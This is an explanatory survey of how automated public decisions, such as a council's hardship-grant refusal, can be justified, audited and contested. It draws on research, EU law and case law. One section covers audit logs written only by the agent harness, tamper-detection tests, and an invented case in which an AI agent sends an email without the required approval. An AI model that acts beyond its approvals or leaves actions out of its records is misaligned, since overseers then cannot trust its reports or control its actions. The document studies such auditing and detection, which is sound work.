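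### A respectable reason in front of a discriminatory one

Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. Another employer might say this sincerely, but here the address may be a convenient way to exclude people who are poorer or belong to an ethnic minority.

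The company has a fairly good answer if reviewers judge only the reason it states. Babic and colleagues allow one exception in their court analogy, where evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would be relevant to the appeal. They call this extreme, but the bribe matters for an ordinary reason: a corrupt judge would have found respectable legal reasons for whichever side paid her, so the quality of her reasons is little evidence of whether she decided properly.

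The same worry arises whenever good reasons are available for either outcome. Suppose the council's guidance does not mention children's accounts. A parent can often draw on the money, which is a reason to count it. The money belongs to the child, which is a reason not to. A language model can write a competent letter either way in seconds. It could refuse one family for the first reason and pay another for the second, and both letters would look sensible. If the refusals went mostly to applicants with foreign surnames, nobody could discover this by reading a single letter. (Whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it is a separate problem.)

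If it were proved that the surname made the difference, the refusal would not be justifiable, because a council must treat people equally. This would be true even though the letter gave an otherwise adequate reason and contained nothing false.

Babic and colleagues offer several responses, the most practical of which is to test outcomes. They imagine a flu outbreak in which a clinic treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients are sicker, the rule is still justified. If the clinic more often fails to recognise sickness in Black patients, it may not be. Someone could find out which is true by examining the patients the clinic turned away, without inspecting any model. The council could compare refusal rates between groups, or change the surname on old applications and rerun them. These tests can catch a good deal of discrimination,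 but they need many cases, and an applicant has only her own.

The council can also fix its norms before it sees the results. Once it has decided whether children's accounts count, nobody can pick the interpretation that suits a particular applicant. In Babic and colleagues' example of what can go wrong otherwise, the clinic notices the racial imbalance, drops its rule and starts treating the poorest patients instead. The final totals may look balanced, but the clinic changed its rationale halfway through, and it should at least tell people that it did and why.

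The most convincing response is to justify the whole process as well as the single decision. The council would have to show that it applies one rule to everyone, that it tests for unequal treatment and that caseworkers can overrule the system. It wouldn't need to explain the model fully, but it would need evidence of how the model treats different people. This position is reasonable, but it partly abandons the original claim that justification doesn't need operative reasons.

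Asking for reasons is worthwhile even when the person giving them may be insincere. Babic and colleagues say that it forces the decision-maker to commit to something others can scrutinise. If the company really wants to hire locally, it should also accept people from poor streets close to its office, and a reviewer can check whether it does. They would not require a justification for every algorithmic stock trade, but they would for decisions about scarce medical care. For cases in between, they suggest giving one on request. They admit that justifications can serve to placate people, and consider this a bad reason for having them.

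They don't want software to write the justifications, at least for now. Facts about what people do or prefer cannot determine which moral principle is correct, and an entire population could approve of slavery without making it right. On that view, the council shouldn't use the language model's letter as its justification until a person has examined and adopted the reasons in it.

### Robbins's dilemma

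Babic and colleagues build on a 2019 paper by the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argued that people should ask for an explanation of the decision rather than of the person or machine that made it. He also raised a difficulty with judging machine decisions by their reasons. People can't tell whether the reasons for an output are acceptable unless they have already worked out which considerations are acceptable. But if they have done that, he wrote, "there is no need to use ML in the first place", because they could write the considerations down as rules.

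Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only applicants' college grades and admission test scores. It could still use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students.

This answers Robbins, but the example gives little support for using black boxes, because with only two inputs the school could fit a short formula that anyone can read. The weights can also be unacceptable even when the considerations are acceptable. For example, the school would need to justify a formula that ignored grades almost completely, and it couldn't do that without knowing the weights.

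Medical imaging is a better example. Doctors may know that a tumour is a good reason to operate without being able to write rules for recognising one in a scan. Machine learning is useful here because it helps establish whether there is a tumour, which doctors can check with a biopsy, while the doctors still supply the norm for when to operate.

Robbins's objection is stronger in the case of the hardship grant. The limits on income and savings are already rules that a few lines of ordinary code could apply. The status of the child's account is a question of interpretation, and a model trained on past decisions could only reproduce caseworkers' earlier answers, which may have been wrong.

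### The child's 1,100 euros

Even if the guidance counts a child's account as the parent's savings, the applicant could defeat the reason for refusing her, for instance by showing that the account is locked until the child turns 18 and that the guidance exempts money a parent cannot access. If the guidance excludes the child's money, the council has no adequate reason left to refuse her and should pay.

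If the guidance doesn't address the question, reasonable people could defend either result. The council should settle it for all applicants before deciding her case. Leaving it to the language model would be worse than choosing either rule, because the model's answer might change from one run to the next.

Suppose that the guidance excludes the child's money and she appeals. While preparing its defence, the council discovers that she also receives 100 euros a month from a lodger. If that counts as income, her total rises from 1,420 to 1,520 euros, which is above the limit. The refusal was then justifiable all along, because the facts supported it even though everyone had overlooked the lodger's money. Under the American rule, the council still could not defend its original decision on this ground. It would have to make a new decision about her income, and she could then dispute whether the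 lodger's money counts.

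## Auditable decisions: what an outsider must be able to check

A decision is auditable if someone independent of the decider can check it against evidence. For the hardship grant, an auditor would need a record of what the council did, access to that record, a standard to compare it with, and no stake in the result. If the council showed her everything but had no settled rule on children's accounts, she could confirm that the savings add up to 6,300 euros but not that this is the right sum to use. If the council gave the audit to the team that chose the system, the auditors would have a stake in the result.

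An outsider also has to know exactly what she is checking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a rule from professional auditing, where auditors, before accepting a job, ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain the evidence. By this definition, a claim is auditable once somebody has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

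Suppose the council claims that a caseworker reviews every refusal. An auditor could narrow this to a testable claim: under version 3 of the council's procedure, a named caseworker opened the bank statements before each refusal letter that went out in March. The council may find that it can't support this claim. Zhao allows the verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable", and expects an auditor who reports "undecidable" to name the missing record. If the council lost a day's review log while moving to a new server, its record-keeping failed, but that doesn't prove that caseworkers skipped the reviews.

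### From the model to the whole process

In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors proposed procedural regularity as a goal for automated decisions. An authority should fix its rules in advance, apply the same rules to everyone, and be able to prove that it did. This requires only consistency, so even an authority with a terrible rule could meet it. According to Brandes's summary, Kroll's 2021 paper on traceability connects the goals of governance to records of how people built a system and what it did.

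Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extend the record to the whole organisation. They call a process reviewable if people keep the technical and organisational records that others need to assess it, from the decision to buy a system to any later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law. Courts that review public decisions mostly ask whether the authority decided properly, and only in exceptional cases whether the result was right. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and can take advice but not hand the whole decision to someone else.

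A court can check much of this without understanding the model. It can examine the factors the designer selected, the data used to train the model, the data entered for this applicant, and the outputs the caseworker relied on. Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and identify records to consider at each stage. In the hardship case, the commissioning records might be the most revealing. Meeting minutes might show that managers asked the supplier to add up every account in the household, while the system's log would contain only the total for each applicant.

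Often nobody keeps such minutes because nobody realises an auditor will want them. Cobbe and colleagues call this unwitting opacity. They want recorded information to be relevant to whoever is owed an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and they don't recommend recording everything. A council could overwhelm an auditor with thousands of pages, but an incomplete record can also direct attention to the wrong part of the process.

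These tests are sensible, but the organisation under review will apply them first. If a council decides that keeping the minutes is disproportionate, its reviewers will not be able to see them. The supplier can also restrict what reviewers see. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because another company owned the system and intellectual property law protected it. They suggest that organisations arrange for suppliers to be open to audit, which is much easier to negotiate before signing the contract.

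### Ten questions about one decision

Reviewability is a method for choosing what to record, but Cobbe and colleagues don't prescribe a format. Brandes, an independent researcher, proposes one for the record of a single decision. To count as sufficient, a record must be true, and someone who has only the record and the sources it cites must be able to explain the decision, bound it (work out what people may rely on it for), re-derive it, and challenge it.

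Brandes derives ten questions from these uses with a removal test, which checks whether a reader can still put a record to all four uses if it answers only nine of the questions.

To explain a decision, a reader needs to know what someone claimed, why the claim wasn't already settled, what material the decider considered, who decided, which rule applied and how, and what status resulted. Setting the decision's limits requires some of the same information, especially the scope of the status and any doubts about it, plus a statement of what the status doesn't establish and what must stay true for it to hold. People tend to read official words too broadly. For example, someone could easily take "refused" to mean that the applicant hid money.

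A reader re-derives the decision by working out the result again from the claim, the material and the rule, then comparing it with the recorded one. The record therefore has to state whether this is possible and which elements, such as a caseworker's judgement, nobody can repeat. A challenge needs a target, which can be the material, the decider's authority or the rule. It also needs a route, and the last of the ten questions is where a challenge goes and on what grounds.

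Here are the ten questions for the hardship refusal, assuming that the guidance does not mention children's accounts and that a caseworker approved the language model's draft. The last column is for an ordinary event log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging joint work by people and AI systems, lists the typical contents of such a log as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.

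| Question | Answer for the hardship refusal | Ordinary event log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim, and who? | The applicant claimed that she qualifies for the grant | Answered |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | The guidance doesn't say whether a child's account counts as the parent's savings | **Blank** |
| 3. What material did the decider consider? | Income of 1,420 euros, accounts of 5,200 and 1,100 euros, and the guidance that the search returned | Answered, for what entered the system |
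| 4. Who or what decided? | A named caseworker, who adopted the model's draft | Partly: the model version |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | The savings limit of 6,000 euros, counting the child's account because the parent can draw on it | Partly: the total of 6,300 euros |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | Refused, for this application only | Partly: the refusal |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | That she hid savings, or that she fails the test for any other benefit | **Blank** |
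| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | The bank balances are correct, and the council still counts children's accounts | **Blank** |
| 9. Can someone re-derive it, and what can't they repeat? | The sum, yes; the model's exact wording and the caseworker's judgement, no | **Blank** |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | To the council's review team, for example because she has no access to the child's account | **Blank** |

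An outsider cannot answer five of the questions from the log and can answer three only in part. Question 5 is the easiest to misread because the total and refusal in the logged output look like a rule and its application, but the output doesn't include the reason the child's 1,100 euros belong in the total. The inputs and the model version would help the outsider try to repeat the decision, though she would have to find out for herself which parts vary.

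Brandes thinks an event log is enough when a rule settles a claim mechanically. On that view, the council could refuse an applicant with 9,000 euros in her own account and keep only the log. This exception would save caseworkers a lot of time, but somebody has to decide which refusals are mechanical. A system that automatically counts a child's money as the parent's would classify a refusal based on that money as routine, and the council would lack a fuller record in the case where it most needed one.

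### Conformance, adequacy, truth and merits

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse when judging a decision record. Conformance means that the record has the required structure, no empty fields and parts that agree with one another, all of which a program can check. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that what the record says about the decision really happened, which nobody can establish from the record alone. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

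Two invented records show why the last two properties must be distinguished from conformance. In the first, annotators split two to one over a label in a dataset, and a model's suggestion matched the minority label, but the record was altered to report unanimous agreement. The altered record passes every automatic check and reads well. Someone would have to compare it with the annotation platform's log to discover that it is false.

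The other record accurately documents a mistake. A rule requires review of any change to a clinical trial's main outcome made after the trial began enrolling patients. The system flagged a change made before enrollment began, and the record includes both the rule and the dates. This record also passes every automatic check, but a reader who applies the rule to the dates can see that the flag is wrong.

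Brandes also tested the automatic checks on 164 altered copies of three synthetic records, each copy with one defect. Schema validation, the usual check that a file has the right fields with the right types of content, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property and accepted the other 113. Of these, 60 had an emptied answer, 23 lacked a field that their subject area required, and 30 had an internal inconsistency, such as a record dated ninety days after the decision. Validation also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that carry the ten answers were empty.

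Three additional checks caught the remaining copies. This isn't surprising, since Brandes designed both the checks and the defects. Brandes warns that the figures don't estimate how well the checks would perform on real records. The five example records Brandes had earlier published with the format are more informative. They passed every check, yet all used the same generic text about how to challenge a decision, whether the subject was a dataset label or a piece of software.

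### Reasons on the public record: the Digital Services Act

The only real records in the study come from the EU's Digital Services Act. When a hosting service removes a user's content or restricts their account, it must send them a statement of reasons, and online platforms also submit their statements to a public database. Brandes found that the 35 attributes in the database's format fully cover the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting status. They partly cover the original claim and what the status doesn't establish. They don't cover why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it.

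The public copy doesn't include how to challenge the decision, so a researcher who has only that copy can't tell whether the user learned where to complain. The omission isn't evidence that platforms break the law, because the public copy has a different purpose and the Act requires this information in the statement sent to the user, which Brandes did not examine.

Brandes then read 25 statements from 25 platforms. Only two had free text that addressed one of the four questions that the format doesn't cover. In one of these, a platform told a host that he could return to short-term lets by updating his registration details. Eighteen of the 25 statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, even though the format has a field for this. The number rises to 24 if the explanation must state a fact about the particular item. In the remaining statement, the platform said it had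 removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions that the extension didn't use.

One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French for "empty". Another statement said that the date of the decision had been copied into the field for the content's date so that the upload would work. Making a field compulsory evidently doesn't ensure that people enter useful or accurate information. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described a more serious problem, with colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, they changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

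The sample of 25 statements is tiny beside the 4.7 billion in the database, and 23 of them come from a single day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The questions came from someone who had already seen the database's format. The study is good evidence that a statement can look complete and contain almost no information, but it can't show how common such statements are.

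### Logs that only the audited party writes

An auditor can ask for more than records. In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With that access alone, she could submit invented applications to the council and discover that its system counts children's savings, but she couldn't see whether the search step had returned an outdated version of the guidance or whether the supplier had known. Even if she gets every file, the audited party may have written all of them, a problem raised in more recent work on agents.

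Zhao proves that such a log can't support a claim that every action met a policy. The earlier claim that a caseworker reviews every refusal is an example. If the council's log for March contains forty refusals, each with a review, those may have been all the refusals, or there may have been a forty-first that nobody reviewed and the council left out. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a forty-first refusal, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so she can only answer "undecidable".

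The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions from the log but never invents them. If it could also invent them, the log would be even weaker evidence. Signatures and hash chains (which tie each entry to the one before) don't change the result, because they protect only the entries in the log and can't reveal that the forty-first refusal was left out.

It is easier to find a fault than to show that there is none. One unreviewed refusal disproves the council's claim, provided that the review log is complete and someone outside the council's control kept it. To support the claim, the auditor needs independent evidence that would have exposed any unreviewed refusal. A mailing company's count of the letters could help. If the company counted forty-one, the system's log may be incomplete, although a caseworker might have written the extra letter by hand.

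Zhao works through a similar case about a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. An auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have sent it from that account. The evidence does show that the agent sent a different email without approval. The agent's log and the gateway both record the agent sending it, and the complete log from the server that issues permissions contains none for that email. The case is an invented teaching example, and Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

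In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks to see who writes the agent's records. In every framework, only the harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, wrote the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software. A model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that kept such a record.

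Records can omit actions even when nobody wants to hide anything. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved record still looked orderly and complete. This problem or one other caused SWE-agent to leave tool calls out of the record on 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model.

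Dai and colleagues also made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. The language model that best distinguished altered records from originals caught 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another caught 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, judging in groups of three, caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. Careful reading is little help when a missing entry leaves no visible gap.

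The researchers had better results with a second record, kept outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. A program compared the two records and looked for entries that appeared in only one. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The comparison has to be systematic, because just giving the second record to the language models hardly changed how often they identified what had gone wrong in a run. These results come from a preprint that used five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, so the detection rates may not carry over to a benefits office.

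The same principle should apply to the council. If it uses a language model on another company's servers, that company may have its own copy of every request and reply, which an auditor could compare with the council's log. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy matched their outside record exactly. But the company would then also hold a copy of the applicant's bank details. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to reach a verdict.

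### What the EU's AI Act requires of logs

European law will soon require logs for many of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the AI Act's basic rule: high-risk systems must technically allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. This is traceability in the weaker sense of good records. According to *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

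The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a database. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits are also high-risk under Annex III, but Article 12 has no such list for them, so it doesn't require the council's log to name the caseworker.

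Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months may be enough for an ordinary appeal but could be far too short for an auditor who wants to compare several years of refusals, so the council should consider such audits when it sets the period.

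Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A council could therefore comply with a log that only its own system writes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures arise from unclear roles, delegation or oversight, which such logs don't capture. This is the paper's reading of the law, and regulators may accept less.

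These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gives delays in technical standards as one reason. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. The Omnibus doesn't change the logging duties, but the Commission may limit some of them for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

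Systems already in service before the new dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the council started using its hardship system in 2026 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may have almost four years before the Act requires it to keep a log. Until then, what an auditor finds will depend on other laws, the council's contract with its supplier, and what the council chose to record.

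## Contestable decisions: what a person needs to overturn one

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can challenge it with evidence that could overturn it. The hardship applicant starts with only a refusal letter, and she may not know what to ask for.

Suppose the council tells her that she would have qualified if the child's account had held 800 euros instead of 1,100. She could treat this as advice, spend 300 euros on a winter coat and school shoes, and apply again. This is called recourse, because she accepts the decision and changes the facts it was based on. Or she could infer that the council counted her child's money, and ask whether it should have. Looking for evidence that the decision was wrong in this way is called contestation.

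*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that researchers have studied recourse thoroughly but neglected contestation, mainly because nobody had defined contestation precisely as a technical problem. Organisations also have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

An explanation that helps with recourse often doesn't help with contestation. Recourse depends on facts people can change, such as their savings. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the facts most useful for a complaint tend to be hard to change, such as race or age. An applicant who is told "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" can't use that as advice, but could use it to start a good complaint.

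### The correct decision and the actual one

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the actual decision with two versions of the correct one. They use y, which is either 1 or 0, to represent something the decision-maker wants to know about a person but can't observe. For the council's risk model, y = 1 could mean that a full check would find a mistake in the application. The normatively correct decision d\* matches the truth, so d\* = y. The council should check her application if it contains a mistake and otherwise leave her alone.

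The council doesn't know y in advance, so it has to rely on features x, such as her income, and accept some risk of error. Let p(x) be the true probability that y = 1 for people with those features, and let τ be the council's threshold of 0.60. The epistemically correct decision d(x) is 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. This decision can still be normatively wrong. If 70 per cent of applications like hers contain a mistake, the council will check all of them under its rule, including the 30 per cent that don't.

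The actual decision uses the features in the council's records and the model's probability estimate, either of which may be wrong. In her case the estimate was 0.62, so the council ordered a check.

"Correct" here means correct by the decision-maker's own standards. A threshold of 0.60 might be unfair, but Freiesleben and colleagues leave that question aside. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and an organisation can't easily dismiss an argument that rests on its own principles.

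They then distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the truth about this person | Evidence that the system never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what this person's features warrant | Wrong feature values, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
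| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some case close to this one | Counterfactuals or Anchors, with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to this one | LIME, with a sound intuition |

In this scheme, a decision can be normatively or epistemically contestable even if nobody can prove the error, so the affected person still needs the evidence in the last column.

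If the recorded features are right, an error at any of the lower three levels implies an error at every level below it. A wrong decision about an applicant is also a wrong decision somewhere in her neighbourhood, and the model can't make a wrong decision without a wrong probability. But an error at the top level doesn't imply an error at the others. If her application is perfect and 70 per cent of similar ones are not, checking it is normatively wrong even though the model made no error.

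### Why explanations show only an error nearby

People can use an explanation to find an error only by comparing the explanation with their intuition about how such decisions ought to work. Freiesleben and colleagues make the generous assumption that this intuition is right, and find that the comparison still proves little about the person's own case.

A model trained on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants rejected someone who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. Intuitively, two nearly identical applications should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them, but that could be the hypothetical one. If the applicant really was a bad risk, the model was right to reject him and would have been wrong to approve the slightly larger loan.

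LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight for the same applicant, so asking for more money raised his chances, though most people would expect the opposite. If LIME's straight line fits the model closely enough, this conflict proves that some of the model's probabilities near his case are wrong. However, a wrong probability may not make the decision wrong. In one of the paper's invented cases, the true probability is 0.6, the model's estimate is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The estimates fall where they should rise, but every decision in the neighbourhood is correct.

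Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision in similar cases. In the credit data, one such rule covered applicants with a particular current account status and a loan of more than 31.5 months. The model rejected all 83 training applicants who met it. The researchers compared this with an assumed rule that people with certain savings should get loans of that length. Ten of the 83 also met the assumed rule, so if that rule is sound, the model was wrong to reject them, though it may have been right about the other 73.

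The result for Anchors needs a qualification, because an applicant who meets the conditions of a sound rule for acceptance can show that her own rejection was wrong, not just someone else's. But her argument rests on the sound rule, and she could have made it without seeing an anchor.

The hardship counterfactual has a similar limit. It shows that the child's money affected the result, but not whether the guidance allows this. It is still useful to someone who had no idea why the council refused her, because she now knows where to look.

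### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the council trains another risk model on the same data. It is just as accurate as the first, but it scores her application 0.55, which would have spared her the full check. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same person. It happens because some of the choices made in training, such as the random seed that starts the process, are arbitrary.

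One rival model proves very little, because someone who trains enough models can probably find one that disagrees about almost any borderline case. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want a set of models drawn at random from the same training process, without regard to the person's features. Suppose the council draws 20 models, of which 13 score her above 0.60 and seven below. At least seven of the 20 must be wrong about her, because seven are wrong if her features warrant a check and 13 are wrong if they don't.

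In general, the probability that the training process produces a model that is wrong about her is at least the smaller of the two shares:

P(d ≠ d̂) ≥ min{P(d̂ = 1), P(d̂ = 0)}

Here d is the epistemically correct decision and d̂ is the decision of a randomly drawn model. For the 20 models, the estimated minimum is 7/20, or 0.35. The result assumes that the recorded features are correct and that the council has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Estimates from small sets of models tend to be too low.

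The figure of 0.35 is the chance that a model drawn at random from the 20 would not have flagged her. It isn't the chance that the council was wrong to flag her, because the 13 models that did flag her may be right. Agreement among the models doesn't prove much either, since 20 models trained on the same biased data could all make the same mistake. A split of 13 to seven is a good reason for a caseworker to look at the file before demanding bank statements. It is a weaker reason to reverse the decision, and a split of 19 to one would be weaker still.

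The rival score also wouldn't help her overturn the refusal, which depended on the savings limit rather than the risk score. To overturn it, she could ask the council to rerun the language model 20 times on the same documents. If seven of those runs approve the grant, the same arithmetic applies.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

A wrong fact is usually much easier to use. Suppose the guidance excludes children's savings, but someone recorded the child's account as the applicant's own, so the system received savings of 6,300 euros instead of 5,200. The applicant needs to see what the council recorded, prove the correct figure with a bank statement, and find out what the system decides with it. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend what-if access, which would let people try a limited number of alternative inputs. If the system approves her with 5,200 euros, the council can defend the refusal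 only by questioning its own system's decision.

This argument relies on the system deciding correctly when it has the right facts, which the argument from rival models gives reason to doubt. She can still argue both that the record is wrong and that, even if it is right, the model is unreliable in cases like hers. But correcting the record won't help if the guidance counts children's savings, because the total would still be 6,300 euros.

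Now suppose the guidance exempts savings that a parent can't use, and a trust deed locks the child's account until the child turns 18. Every figure in the council's records is correct, but the system has no field for trust deeds, and nobody read the one she attached. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for further facts, like this deed, that would change which decision is warranted. They compare such evidence to the earlier drafts a student produces to answer an accusation of cheating. The idea rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

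They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof holds for a threshold of 0.5, but not for every threshold. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.62 probability of a mistake. At a threshold of 0.60, the council checks them all, and on average 38 of the checks are needless. New evidence then divides the applicants into 50 people at 0.66 and 50 at 0.58. The council now checks only the first 50, and on average it makes 17 needless checks and misses 29 mistakes, a total of 46 errors instead of 38.

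The principle holds if one weights errors by their severity rather than just counting them. A threshold of 0.60 implies that a needless check is 1.5 times as bad as a missed mistake. With that weighting, the total falls from 57 to 54.5.

Overruling evidence is hard to use for a different reason. The council has no model that can process a trust deed, so the applicant has to explain to a person why the deed matters. That should be manageable for the refusal, since the guidance contains the exemption. It would be much harder for the risk score, because nobody knows how far a trust deed should lower the score from 0.62.

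### Evidence that is enough for a review

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that someone should review the case. They require stronger evidence to overturn the decision. If seven of 20 models gave a different result, that would probably meet the standard for review, and so might the loan applicant's discovery that he should have asked for more money.

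They also cover discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside as an ethical ground for contesting. One of their examples is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He would also need to show that his illness lowered the result and had little to do with the job, and reports from his earlier jobs could help show this. By contrast, "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own.

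This is consistent with the argument that counterfactuals reveal only an error somewhere nearby. That argument concerns whether the model predicted the applicant's prospects correctly, while his complaint is that the decision depended on his race. When a norm forbids basing a decision on a particular ground, evidence that the ground changed the outcome is what he needs to contest it.

Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult because many can be true at once. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that he needed another year's experience without mentioning that he would also have been hired if he were white. Changing one forbidden feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three forbidden features there are seven combinations to test,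 and with ten there are 1,023.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own counterfactuals to the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. They limit the queries because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Their proposal is very close to what-if access, but takes more account of the fact that most people wouldn't know what to ask. It would also cost more, and they leave open how much cost is tolerable.

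The two papers agree about data errors. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it mentioned that ratio, so the bank should simply show her the record. Another of their examples involves overruling evidence, although they don't call it that. A model predicts that Yaojun is at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, and patients with thalassemia tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet shows him why his diagnosis matters.

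They differ most over what the two sides want. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the decision to be correct, and accept that many real disputes aren't like this. Huang and Grote assume that the organisation may prefer the person not to find the error. The second assumption seems safer when designing people's rights, since even a well-meaning council saves money by refusing a grant. The different standards of evidence are easier to reconcile, because the applicant needs the lower one to get her file reopened and the higher one to change the result.

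### Rights under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an organisation makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as one probably would for a council grant, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The right to contest gives people a procedure and a chance to submit documents such as the trust deed. Article 22 doesn't expressly require the organisation to justify the decision or produce evidence.

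A caseworker's approval might take the refusal outside Article 22. But *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The applicant could make a similar argument if caseworkers nearly always adopt the language model's draft, though the ruling was about a score that one company supplied to another.

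Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data and, for automated decisions under Article 22, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Yet Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and said of its method only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

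The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real result. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be concise and intelligible enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

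A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the Court, even though Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals alone can't meet the demands of the right to contest. The Court was deciding what counts as an intelligible explanation, and it didn't claim that a counterfactual would prove an error. Article 15 also gives people access to their personal data, which is more useful for proving an error because they can check whether the data are correct. The hardship applicant could use this access to find that her child's account was recorded under her own name.

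Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly, as arguably entitling people to what-if access and to information about predictive multiplicity. The judgment gives some support to what-if access, since it accepts an account of how different data would change the result, but it doesn't discuss rival models.

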